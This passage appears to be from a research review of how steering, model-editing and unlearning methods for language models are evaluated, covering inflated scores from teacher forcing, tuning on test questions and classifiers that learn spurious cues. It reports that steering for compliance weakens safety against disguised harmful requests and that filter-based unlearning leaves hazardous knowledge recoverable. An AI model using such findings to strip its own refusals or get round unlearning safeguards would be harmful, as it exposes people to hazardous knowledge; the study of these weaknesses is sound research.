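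Selection probably doesn't explain most of that loss, since Panickssery and colleagues had not picked the best layer for the 13B model. Ding and colleagues used layer 14 instead of 13, and their prompts or questions may also have differed. The unsteered refusal score was 0.78 in one paper and 0.67 in the other, so the two set-ups can't have been identical.

The Base64 results may be weak evidence about steering, even though they look alarming. Nearly all the scores are close to 0.5, as they would be if the models couldn't read the encoded questions and guessed. The benchmark measures robustness by dividing the probability under stress by the probability on ordinary questions, without subtracting the unsteered model's probability under the same stress. A vector with no effect on a model that always guesses would therefore get a perfect score.

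Ding and colleagues also set pass marks for control, general ability and robustness. To pass on control, a method had to raise the target answer's average probability by at least 15 points, to at least 0.70. It also had to improve accuracy by a minimum amount and keep variation in the effect within a limit. On refusal, CAA and a version of Inference-Time Intervention failed the control test on all four models. A method that raised the probability from 0.65 to 0.77 would also fail, so failing doesn't mean that steering had no effect. CAA passed the general ability test on all four models, while the Inference-Time Intervention variant failed it on all four. The variant added one vector at a whole layer, whereas the original steers selected heads and so may do less damage.

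### Side effects

*SteeringSafety* measures what else changes when researchers steer for one kind of behaviour. It covers five methods, three models and 17 datasets. The researchers made models more willing to answer harmful requests, less prone to hallucination or less biased, and then measured the behaviours that they had not targeted. They summarize the unintended changes as

E = √[(1/n) Σ (sᵢ − bᵢ)²]

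where sᵢ and bᵢ are the steered and unsteered scores on untargeted dataset i, and n is the number of such datasets.

Reasoning barely changed, with E below 2%. Social behaviours such as sycophancy changed most, and the worst single drop was 76%. E squares each change, so improvements count as side effects and sampling noise raises E. This makes small values hard to interpret, but noise can't explain a drop of 76%.

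Dividing the intended gain by E gives a rough measure of how efficient a method is. CAA's ratio exceeded 1 in only one of nine combinations of model and target (4.14, for reducing bias in Llama-3.1-8B). It was negative in two, meaning the target behaviour moved the wrong way. Two methods that remove a direction from the activations did much better at making models answer harmful requests, with ratios from 4.5 to 9.4. But CAA was among the best methods for one kind of hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, where it raised accuracy by 50% over its starting value. Hardly any method helped on that test in the other two models.

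How researchers choose the configuration affects side effects as well as gains. By default, the search excluded configurations that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this check, the intended effects on harmfulness and hallucination were at least as large, but side effects more than doubled in many cases. Researchers who search only for the largest gain can therefore choose a configuration with large side effects.

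Goyal and Daumé studied steering models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. They built unconstrained vectors only to increase compliance with such requests, and compared them with constrained vectors, whose training examples also included refusals of harmful requests. The table gives changes in percentage points for difference-in-means vectors, with the unconstrained result first.

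| Model | Compliance with harmless requests, same source | Compliance with harmless requests, new source | Safety on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9 / +8 | +14 / +15 | −3 / −4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +11 / +10 | +34 / +34 | −2 / −2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +30 / +32 | +26 / +31 | −5 / −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +18 / +18 | +20 / +19 | +4 / +4 |

The gains carried over well to a new dataset, and the constraint made almost no difference. One likely reason is that Goyal and Daumé chose the strength and position, apparently for both kinds of vector, by compliance with harmless requests minus compliance with harmful ones, so the choice of settings constrained even the "unconstrained" vectors. The exception was a method that trains the vector directly on example answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the constraint turned that method's 32-point gain on the new dataset into a 21-point loss.

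Both kinds of vector also made the models more vulnerable to adversarially disguised harmful requests. The validation questions used to choose the settings contained no such requests, so that choice could not protect against them.

### Did the re-testers tune too little?

When a re-test gives disappointing results, the method's inventors can reply that the re-tester tuned it less than they did. This reply is stronger against some studies than others.

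| Re-test | What the re-testers searched | Questions used for the search |
|---|---|---|
| Pres and colleagues | Nothing new | None |
| Da Silva and colleagues, function vectors | Every layer, 8 numbers of heads, 8 strengths | The reported test questions |
| Wu and colleagues | 14 strengths for each concept | 5 separate instructions |
| Ding and colleagues | Layers, and 9 or 14 strengths | Held-out questions for the strength |
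| *SteeringSafety* | Every second layer in the middle of the model | Validation questions |
| Goyal and Daumé | Every layer, 5 token positions, 5 strengths | 100 validation examples |

The results for function vectors best support the reply, because testing only the default settings would have badly understated the method. With those settings, function vectors reached 90% of the accuracy of five-example prompting in only 20% of cases, and a full search raised this to 52%. The default uses a few attention heads, which suited the model that the inventors studied most, but Mistral-7B needed at least 128 on one task.

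The full search, by contrast, overstated accuracy, because Da Silva and colleagues chose the best configuration on the same 50 word pairs they used to report its score. In a model with 32 layers, they tried 2,048 configurations, compared with 64 under the default settings. If luck were independent between configurations, the larger search could inflate accuracy by about 8 points more than the smaller one. Some of the improvement from 20% to 52% is therefore probably luck. The remaining failures are more convincing because they occurred despite this advantage. In 24% of cases, even the best configuration did not reach half of the five-example accuracy.

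The same applies to DoLa. Da Silva and colleagues first tried four groups of layers, then six values of DoLa's other setting, and kept the best result on the test questions. Three models still did worse with DoLa than without it. The researchers could not try every group of layers, but the settings they tried made little difference.

The reply is weaker against Pres and colleagues. They used Panickssery and colleagues' own CAA vectors at layer 13 of the same 7B model, with the multiplier of 2 that Panickssery and colleagues used for their free-text example. For Inference-Time Intervention, they used a steered model that the method's inventors had released. A different steering strength might still have done better on their new measure, since they didn't tune the strength for it.

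Wu and colleagues probably understated how well steering works somewhat. They chose among 14 strengths using five instructions, which is noisy, and they fixed the layers in advance because sparse autoencoders were available there. The layer matters a good deal. In the 2B model, difference in means scored 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20. Better tuning might let ReFT-r1 match prompting on that model, where it trailed by only 0.065 at layer 10. On the 9B model, difference in means would have to more than triple its best score to match prompting, which seems too much to expect from tuning alone.

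Ding and colleagues' results include a clear case of poor tuning. They chose a single strength for each method and model across all eight behaviours. For a method based on principal component analysis, which uses the main direction of variation in the activations, they chose 20 on Llama-2-7B-Chat. At that strength, the probability of the target answer for hallucination fell from 0.59 to 0.36. Tuning for hallucination alone would have avoided this drop, because the candidate strengths included zero. This criticism applies less to CAA, whose chosen strength was 1 on every model, well inside the range they searched.

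Goyal and Daumé ran the widest search that kept the test questions separate, trying about 800 combinations for a model with 32 layers, and found some of the most dependable gains. This result fits the inventors' reply, although reducing needless refusals may be an easier target than most. It also suggests that a user who wants similar gains must be prepared to repeat such a search for each new model. For function vectors, the inventors' published settings were a poor guide to what worked elsewhere.

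## How much of model editing's reported success survives a realistic test?

On average, less than half of the reported success survived when Yang and colleagues re-tested six editing methods in 2025. With the scoring that editing papers normally use, the methods succeeded about 96% of the time. When the edited models had to answer real questions in their own words, the success rate was 38.5% for Llama-2-7b-chat and 38.9% across all three models tested. The gap came mainly from a flawed measure and less from harder questions. The study doesn't isolate the effect of tuning on the test questions.

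### Six methods and a new benchmark

The six methods work in quite different ways. The table shows how often each one got Llama-2-7b-chat to give the intended answer on QAEdit, the benchmark Yang and colleagues built for the re-test.

| Method | How it works | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Trains part of one layer on the new answer | 100% | 61.1% |
| MEND | Uses a second network, trained beforehand, to work out the weight changes | 94.2% | 33.3% |
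| ROME | Makes a small change to the layer that seems to hold the fact | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | Extends ROME to several layers and many facts at once | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| GRACE | Leaves the weights alone and looks up stored corrections as the model runs | 98.3% | 1.2% |
| WISE | Keeps edits in a side memory, with a router that decides when to use it | 99.8% | 21.6% |

QAEdit has 19,249 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI. The other two models that Yang and colleagues edited were Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. They tested each model only on questions it had answered wrongly before editing, which left at least 10,213 questions per model. They tested each edit on its own, restoring the original model before making the next one.

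### How the usual test flatters a method

Researchers usually test an edit with the unchanged edit prompt, but Yang and colleagues began it with a short instruction to answer the question. Prompts vary much more than this in real use.

Researchers also normally use teacher forcing, a technique borrowed from training. The model predicts each token of the answer after seeing the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. If x is the question, y₁, y₂, … is the correct answer and ŷ₁, ŷ₂, … are the model's own choices, the model predicts token j from these inputs:

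- Teacher forcing: x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁
- Free generation: x, ŷ₁, …, ŷⱼ₋₁

In free generation, one wrong token can make the rest of the answer wrong. Teacher forcing replaces the wrong token with the right one before the model goes on. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that this takes little compute, because the model can process the whole answer in a single pass. Some researchers also defend the technique because changed predictions do show that the edit influenced the model, but real users can't supply the answer they are asking for. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025), an assessment of ten editing methods, calls this kind of testing to some extent "a form of cheating".

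The usual test also cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer, so nothing the model would write afterwards counts. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the question is when April Fools' Day ends at noon, and the target answer is "April 1st". The edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which the usual test would mark as correct because the first two words match the target.

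The score is then the share of tokens that match:

match ratio = (number of positions where ŷⱼ = yⱼ) / (number of tokens in the correct answer)

Teacher forcing inflates scores mainly through this partial credit. The models in these experiments always chose the most likely token, so a model that gets every token right with teacher forcing would also produce those tokens without it. The two methods differ only when the answer is at least partly wrong. Suppose the target is "Horacio Coppola", each name is one token, and the model's first choice is "Antonio". With teacher forcing, the model is then given "Horacio", may well continue with "Coppola", and scores 50%. In free generation, it would have to continue from "Antonio".

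In the realistic test, the model writes until it produces a full stop, a line break or an end-of-text marker. GPT-4o-mini then judges whether the whole answer is correct.

### What each change costs

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of these changes on Llama-3-8b using 3,000 questions from QAEdit. Each row in the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. MEND is missing from the table because it doesn't work with this model's architecture.

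| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.908 | 0.998 |
| With an instruction before the question | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.838 | 0.412 |
| With free generation | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.592 | 0.036 |
| With a judge model instead of the match ratio | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.482 | 0.003 |
| With output that ends naturally | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.108 | 0.000 |

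ROME lost 43 points in all and WISE lost 80. For both, about half the loss came at the last step, when the output no longer stopped at the length of the correct answer. GRACE lost 59 points from the instruction alone. It applies a stored correction only when the model's activations closely resemble those from the original edit, and a few extra words apparently prevented that match.

How much each step changes the score depends on the order of the steps. When Yang and colleagues also ran the later steps without the instruction, FT-M kept its perfect score until the last step, where it fell from 1.000 to 0.202. Four of the five methods ended with lower scores without the instruction than with it. The instruction makes the edited answer harder to elicit, but it seems to help the model stop once it has answered.

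Some of the loss at the last step also depends on what counts as an error. Edited models often kept repeating the correct answer, which the judge was instructed to mark as incorrect. A person could still find the right answer in that output, so the repetition would do less harm than a false statement added after the answer. Yang and colleagues give examples of both but don't report how common each was.

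Another reason to treat the individual steps as rough estimates is that ROME's score on Llama-3-8b in the realistic test was 0.691 on all 10,467 questions but 0.556 on the 3,000. Sampling error on 3,000 questions is less than one point, so the two runs probably differed in some other way.

### Harder questions are not the main cause

Yang and colleagues also ran both tests on two older benchmarks, ZsRE and CounterFact. ZsRE consists of factual questions with deliberately changed answers, and CounterFact consists of false statements for the model to adopt. The table shows the average over all methods and models.

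| Benchmark | Edit question, usual test | Edit question, realistic test | Rewording, usual test | Rewording, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 0.956 | 0.438 | 0.792 | 0.400 |
| CounterFact | 0.965 | 0.557 | 0.405 | 0.283 |
| QAEdit | 0.956 | 0.389 | 0.779 | 0.351 |

Changing the test lowered scores on the edit questions by 41 to 57 points. In the realistic test, scores on QAEdit were only 5 points lower than on ZsRE and 17 points lower than on CounterFact. The new questions are therefore somewhat harder, but scores would have dropped a lot even without them.

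The methods also differed much more in the realistic test than in the usual one. On Llama-2-7b-chat, all six scored between 93% and 100% on QAEdit in the usual test and between 1% and 61% in the realistic one. The usual scores gave little reason to prefer ROME to GRACE.

### After 1,000 successive edits

People who use editing to keep a model up to date would need to make many corrections to the same model. Yang and colleagues therefore made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another, without going back to the original model. These are the results for Llama-2-7b-chat:

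| Method | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, usual test | 1,000 edits, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 0.611 | 0.973 | 0.531 |
| MEND | 0.333 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| ROME | 0.585 | 0.114 | 0.001 |
| MEMIT | 0.552 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| GRACE | 0.012 | 0.370 | 0.015 |
| WISE | 0.216 | 0.802 | 0.195 |

The realistic score after 1,000 edits averaged 9.3% across the three models, or about 3% without FT-M. FT-M scored higher, but its locality score on Llama-2-7b-chat was only 0.072, meaning that after editing, the model got wrong most of the unrelated questions it had previously answered correctly.

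The usual scoring, which relies on teacher forcing, hid a large loss for FT-M and WISE. MEND, ROME and MEMIT failed even under that scoring, so researchers could miss their collapse only by testing one edit at a time.

A smaller experiment with MEMIT suggests what goes wrong. Yang and colleagues edited Llama-3-8b with five batches of 20 questions and re-tested the earlier batches after each new one. Later edits damaged earlier ones, and new edits became less effective. MEMIT worked best with all 1,000 edits in a single batch, but no method reached 30% on this model at any batch size they tried.

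### Is this tuning on the test set?

Most of the 57-point fall on QAEdit is not a selection effect. A selection effect would have lowered scores on new questions even with the old scoring. QAEdit's questions were new, and the average score on them with the old scoring was 95.6%, the same as on ZsRE. Differences in difficulty between the two datasets could hide a small selection effect, but there is no sign of a large one.

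The usual test could still have shaped the methods more broadly. It supplies the correct earlier tokens and length, so teaching the model to recover from a wrong start or stop at the right point doesn't improve a method's score. Developers who compare designs by this score will tend to keep those that do well with that help, whether or not they work without it. Held-out questions scored the same way would not reveal the problem.

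There is some evidence that this happened. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier editing code left the end-of-text marker out of the target answers, so the models never learned to stop after them. That omission doesn't lower the score when the test cuts off the output at the right length. GRACE and WISE, which Yang and colleagues describe as recent state-of-the-art methods, also lost the most in the re-test. But two methods are too few to establish a pattern, and both mainly aim to leave other knowledge untouched.

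Yang and colleagues didn't try to measure this kind of adaptation. Measuring it would require developing or tuning the same methods against each test separately, then comparing them on new questions. They describe their study as proof that the problems exist, not a full survey of editing methods.

### Newer methods on the stricter test

Many editing papers have since dropped teacher forcing or moved it to an appendix. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes free generation a core measure, and *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for all its predictions. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), a judge model rates the edited model's actual answers from 0 to 5 and gives the lower score in unclear cases.

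The best scores on the stricter test are now much higher. Yang, Tang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the original re-test, achieved them with ordinary fine-tuning. They went through the whole list of facts several times, as in normal training, whereas earlier editing papers trained the model on each fact until it learned it before moving on to the next. With 1,000 ZsRE edits on Mistral-7B, this change alone raised FT-M's success rate from 41.1% to 100%.

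Yang, Tang and colleagues' full method, LocFT-BF, also trains on several facts at a time and changes only a selected part of the model. After 3,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its success rate was 99.0%, compared with 64.5% for AlphaEdit, which restricts weight changes to directions that should leave other knowledge alone, and 4.2% for WISE. They added the end-of-text marker to the target answers for every method, so the marker gave LocFT-BF no special advantage. But LocFT-BF needs access to all the earlier facts whenever it retrains, which makes its task easier than strict one-by-one editing.

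This result involves some tuning on the evaluation benchmark, because the place to edit in the Llama model was chosen by testing 160 places with 1,000 ZsRE edits, and results were then reported on ZsRE. Selection can't have added much to the 99.0%, because nearly every place tested gave near-perfect success. Success was also 96.3% on QAEdit, with a different model and a place chosen by a general rule. Success on reworded questions varied much more between places. It was 75.8% on ZsRE with the Llama model but 40.7% in the QAEdit check, though the change of model and data could also explain that difference.

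LocFT-BF did much worse when a rival group tested it. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) made 3,000 ZsRE edits to the same Llama model and scored them in several ways. Their own method, also called CrispEdit, fine-tunes the model while blocking weight changes that would harm its general ability.

| Method | Teacher forcing | Realistic test, with instruction | Realistic test, without instruction |
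|---|---|---|---|
| CrispEdit | 99.1% | 80.5% | 57.4% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.1% | 69.5% | 25.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 99.1% | 46.8% | 9.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 86.7% | 70.1% | 48.1% |
| UltraEdit | 61.9% | 20.0% | 22.7% |

Teacher forcing couldn't distinguish the top three methods, and it placed AlphaEdit well below plain fine-tuning, even though AlphaEdit easily beat fine-tuning in the realistic test.

Researchers can still tune on a stricter test. CrispEdit has a setting that controls how many directions of change it blocks. Ikram and colleagues tried seven values on the same 3,000 edits they report results for, and used the best or nearly the best value for each benchmark. With so many questions, luck could add at most about 1 point, but the choice of value affects the score far more. On ZsRE they used 0.7, which gave 80.5%. The value they used for the other two benchmarks, 0.9, would have given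 71.2%, almost the same as AlphaEdit's 70.1%. CrispEdit would still have damaged the model far less than AlphaEdit, which lowered the model's MMLU score from 69.5% to 52.7%.

Other researchers have started to train directly for the new test. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) edits the model, then trains it with reinforcement learning. The model writes complete answers and earns a reward for getting the new fact right, keeping to the required format, adding nothing superfluous and not contradicting itself. After 1,000 successive QAEdit edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, EtCon succeeded 70.7% of the time, compared with 34.1% for FT-M, 18.2% for AlphaEdit and 12.7% for the unedited model.

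This is also adaptation to a measure, but the rewarded behaviour is much closer to what users want. When Li, Wang and colleagues removed the reward for clean answers, the model learned to give both the old and the new fact. Their method did less well on questions that require the model to combine an edited fact with others. On a benchmark of such questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the edited fact 54.1% of the time but answered 24.2% of the two-step questions correctly.

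### Realistic tests still disagree

Several groups, including Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, have tested AlphaEdit and UltraEdit on ZsRE with the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct model, free generation and a judge. The success rates vary enormously.

| Test | Edits | Unedited model | AlphaEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 1,000 | 34.0% | 84.4% | 56.6% |
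| Ikram and colleagues, with instruction | 3,000 | 2.1% | 70.1% | 20.0% |
| Yang, Tang and colleagues | 3,000 | not given | 64.5% | 34.9% |
| Ikram and colleagues, without instruction | 3,000 | 2.9% | 48.1% | 22.7% |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | 1,000, one at a time | 2.8% | 18.7% | not tested |

Part of the difference comes from the target answers. Gu and colleagues taught the model the true answers, and the unedited model already gave about a third of them. Other groups used altered answers. The groups also edited different numbers of facts at once and used different prompts. Success rates in free generation are therefore hard to interpret without these details, and comparing them between papers can be as misleading as comparing rates from the old test with rates from the new one.

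### Does the stricter test go far enough?

Some critics think that even free generation makes edits look better than they are. Gu and colleagues asked edited models to choose between the old answer and the new one. AlphaEdit raised the share of new answers chosen to 79.4%, from 33.7% for the unedited model. UltraEdit reached only 37.3%, although the judge had accepted 56.6% of its written answers. RLEdit, which uses a second network to predict the weight changes, reached 41.9%, compared with 58.9% for its written answers.

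Gu and colleagues conclude that such methods change what the model writes without replacing what it believes. A simpler explanation is that the edits trained the model to write an answer, which didn't carry over to choosing one from a list. Steering, by contrast, often works for multiple-choice questions but not for written answers. Either way, an edit that works in only one format is of limited use.

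Gu and colleagues also object that judge models are expensive and sensitive to the wording of their instructions. Short factual answers may not need a judge, since Pohl and colleagues found that exact string matching rarely rejected a correct answer in their tests.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, found that all nine methods they tested can make a model give the new answer even when the word "not" makes it wrong. In one example, they edited a model to say that Danielle Darrieux's mother language is English instead of French. The edited model also wrote "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". Liu and colleagues argue that the edit merely ties the name to the new word, and that editing papers miss this because they test only questions to which the new word is the right answer. The failure is less serious if unedited models often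 make the same mistake with facts from their ordinary training. But the methods also did much worse when the model had to say whether the new fact was true or false, which is harder to explain as a general weakness with the word "not".

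## Do unlearning benchmarks reward fitting the test questions?

The most popular unlearning benchmarks reward fitting the test questions. A method can score well by telling forget questions apart from retain questions, even if the model keeps all of its knowledge. Thaker and colleagues identified three published methods that had trained on test questions. Choosing settings that score well by chance is probably a smaller problem in unlearning than in steering, because most unlearning tests have hundreds or thousands of questions.

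### TOFU and WMDP

Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from an online reading list. Five benchmarks accounted for nearly half of all evaluations, and papers using those five had received over 80% of the citations. Two of the five, TOFU and WMDP, appeared in 31% of the papers. They acknowledge that the list may not represent the whole field, but a weakness in TOFU or WMDP affects a lot of research.

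TOFU has 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, 20 for each. Researchers train a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. Researchers can therefore train a second copy without the authors to be forgotten and use it as the ideal result.

To compare the two models, researchers compute a truth ratio for each forget question:

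R = (geometric mean of the probabilities of several wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded correct answer)

Each probability is adjusted for the answer's length. A statistical test then compares the distribution of R in the unlearned model with that in the retrained one, and its p-value is the "forget quality". A high value counts as success, but it means only that the test found no clear difference. In the 1% setting, which has 40 questions, the test detects a difference at the usual 5% level only if the widest gap between the two distributions exceeds 30 percentage points.

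*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge with 4,157 questions written by experts, each with four options. A later version has 3,668, according to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025). Successful unlearning should reduce accuracy on these questions to about 25%, the level of guessing, without reducing accuracy on MMLU. The benchmark also includes scientific papers and software documents as text for unlearning, so developers don't need to train on the questions.

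### How RMU works, and whether it fits the test

Li, Pan and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). It trains a few layers of the model to minimize

‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖²

averaged over all tokens. Here h is the activation at one layer of the model in training, and h₀ is the activation at the same layer of an unchanged copy. The vector u is a random direction, fixed at the start, c sets the size of the target activation, and α sets the weight of the second term.

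The first term pushes activations on forget text towards c·u. Later layers have trouble processing such activations, so the model can no longer use the information it has learned. The second term keeps activations on other text as they were. Li, Pan and colleagues used Wikipedia articles for this other text because harmless text worked better in practice when it differed clearly from the forget text.

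These are the results for a model called Zephyr-7B:

| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| MMLU, college biology | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4% | 25.9% |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% |

Overall MMLU accuracy hardly changed, but the model lost nearly all of its measurable knowledge of ordinary virology. MMLU covers so many subjects that a heavy loss in one or two barely affects the average.

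Li, Pan and colleagues kept the WMDP questions out of RMU's training, but the biology text the model was trained to forget included the papers used to write the questions. A low score could therefore mean that the model had lost the contents of those papers but kept similar knowledge from other sources.

They had a partial check on this because, during development, they had removed 122 biology questions from the public set as too sensitive. After unlearning with CUT, an early version of the method, two models had similar accuracy on these private questions and the public ones. This is good evidence that the method hadn't just fitted the public questions, but it doesn't show how the models would do on questions in another format. With so few private questions, the standard error is also about 4 points.

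Li, Pan and colleagues also compared settings by accuracy on WMDP and MMLU. If they picked RMU's final settings that way, they tuned on the evaluation set, but the inflation would be small. Even with only 1,000 biology questions, the best of 100 useless settings would appear to lower accuracy by about 4 points by chance, while RMU lowered it by 32 points.

### Training on the test questions

Thaker and colleagues cite two papers for training and testing on the same questions. Both used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers.

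The practice seems to continue. *EvoMU* (2026) searches over candidate training objectives for unlearning, using the WMDP biology questions as its forget set and measuring forgetting by the fall in accuracy on WMDP biology. Unless some questions were held out for testing, its results show only that a model can unlearn particular questions, which is much easier than unlearning a subject. By contrast, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports training on the papers and documents supplied with WMDP and using the questions only for testing.

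The name filter for TOFU, which refuses whenever a forget author's name appears, made only one error in the hardest setting, on an item that gave just an author's last name. The filter also doesn't affect TOFU's questions about real authors and world facts, because they never mention the invented authors. But its near-perfect accuracy isn't an official TOFU score. The truth ratio is undefined because the filter always gives the same refusal. A model never trained on the invented authors would also be more likely to make up an answer than to refuse.

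### How ECO learned a line added by the test software

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes ECO, a method that also leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small classifier first checks whether a prompt falls within the topic to be forgotten. If it does, ECO adds noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens, so that the model can't answer properly. All other prompts go through unchanged.

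After unlearning, Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell to 24.7% on WMDP biology and 24.4% on WMDP cybersecurity, while its MMLU accuracy stayed at 58.9%. The four larger models in the main comparison also lost no accuracy on MMLU.

Thaker and colleagues found that the classifier in the first version of the paper relied on a line unrelated to danger. The test software begins every question with a line saying that multiple-choice questions about some topic follow. For MMLU, the topic is often something like "college biology", while WMDP's topics never include the word "college". When they removed the line, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, worse than a coin toss.

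Liu, Wang and colleagues had taken several precautions. They describe training one WMDP classifier on a random 10% of the questions and another on 300 questions that GPT-4 wrote in the same style. They also used synthetic questions to choose the amount of noise. And they addressed a related risk, that the classifier would treat the presence of a topic line as a sign of danger. Most of their harmless training examples had no topic line, so they added some that did.

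None of this could reveal the remaining problem, because the held-out questions had the same kind of topic line. A test without that line would have exposed the problem.

In a later version, Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier had learned the topic line and describe retraining it on 3,000 synthetic problems without the line. The ECO scores in their main WMDP table are the same as in the earlier version. That could happen if both classifiers flagged every WMDP question and no MMLU question, but the table alone isn't enough to confirm that they did.

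They also tested ECO on reworded and disguised prompts. After extra training on varied prompts, the WMDP classifier missed 1% of reworded prompts and 3.5% of those with text resembling a jailbreak (an attempt to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). It wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of harmless prompts. These results are much better than 37%, but the test prompts were still rewritten benchmark questions.

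The classifier did worse on a harder test, in which Liu, Wang and colleagues included only two chemistry questions in the training data. It missed 13% of the held-out forget questions and wrongly flagged 10% of the retain questions, using a cautious rule that treated uncertain cases as dangerous. A classifier that had learned to recognize dangerous knowledge in general should depend less on having seen examples from each subject.

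### Why a held-out score still doesn't show unlearning

Thaker and colleagues built their own classifier for WMDP. When they first trained it on the papers and documents supplied with the benchmark, it sorted the test questions no better than chance, probably because scientific articles look nothing like exam questions. So they trained it on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and kept the other half for testing.

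The table shows a model's accuracy with this classifier in front of it. The results for RMU come from Li, Pan and colleagues.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 45.8% | 57.1% |
| Classifier, all questions | 32.8% | 40.5% | 38.2% | 55.7% |
| Classifier, held-out half | 31.7% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 54.1% |

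On WMDP, the classifier did slightly better on the held-out questions than on the full set. On MMLU it did slightly worse. Since the full set includes the training half, accuracy on that half must have been about 57.3%, so the real gap between seen and unseen MMLU questions was roughly 3 points. That is a modest loss, and by the usual standard of held-out testing the classifier passes, except on cybersecurity, where it changed little. (RMU's chemistry score didn't move because Li, Pan and colleagues chose not to unlearn chemistry.)

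But the classifier leaves the model unchanged, so anyone who can run the model without the classifier gets the original answers. The held-out half also contains the same two kinds of question as the training half, so the classifier only has to tell WMDP questions from MMLU questions. That is much easier than recognizing dangerous requests in general. The classifier failed after training on scientific papers, which suggests that it wouldn't recognize the same subject in another format.

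An earlier paper by Thaker and two colleagues, *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), reports a similar finding. A filter that used a model with no knowledge of the WMDP training texts could still separate the two sets, because WMDP questions are written at expert level. The paper also reports that, in every WMDP category, prompt instructions alone came within 2% of SSD, an unlearning method that changes the model's weights.

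A company that puts a filter in front of its own model needs to know how often the filter fails on real requests, which a comparison of WMDP with MMLU doesn't measure.

### Asking two questions at once

Real requests can mix material from the forget set and the retain set. To test such requests, Thaker and colleagues joined pairs of TOFU questions. One pair asks for the name of an author born in Astana on a certain date, then for the name of an author born in Accra. Only the first author is in the forget set. A model retrained without the forget-set authors made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly.

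When a prompt combined a question about protected information with a harmless one, unlearned models treated the two as a single unit. One model trained to prefer refusals replied that it wasn't sure it could help, which left the harmless question unanswered. That refusal only made the model less useful, but ECO let the whole prompt through, and the model named both authors, revealing the information ECO was supposed to protect.

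Thaker and colleagues then measured how closely answers to retain questions matched the correct ones, with and without a forget question in the same prompt. Adding the forget question lowered scores a lot for ECO and the refusal-trained model, which both tended to refuse the whole prompt. Scores stayed stable for gradient ascent, a simple method that trains the model to make the forget answers less likely, but its score on single questions was already lower. When a response had no clear second part, the researchers scored all of it as the answer to the retain question, which can lower the measured precision even if the response contains the right name.

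The same research group later extended the test to four benchmarks. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the original model's answer to a retain question reappeared, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer. A score of 1 means the whole original answer reappeared. The table gives results for gradient ascent and for negative preference optimization (NPO), a related method.

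| Benchmark | Gradient ascent, retain question alone | Gradient ascent, both questions | NPO, retain question alone | NPO, both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| WMDP | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| RWKU (real celebrities) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

Adding a forget question cut the scores by at least half in every row, but some of this loss may be unrelated to unlearning. The published results don't include the original model's score when it receives both questions, and it too may word its answer differently. In one published example, the original model states Euler's theorem one way when asked about it alone but begins quite differently when the question follows one about a virus, so its score would also have fallen.

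Another problem with the WMDP row is that the unlearned models were already badly damaged. After gradient ascent, perplexity on retain questions alone was 108, compared with 1.4 for the original model, so much of the text was probably nonsense even without a forget question. The Harry Potter results are more informative because perplexity on the retain questions stayed below 2 for both methods.

### Changing one wrong answer

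For their other change, Thaker and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in WMDP's forget text. They left out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", because the new option might have been correct for those.

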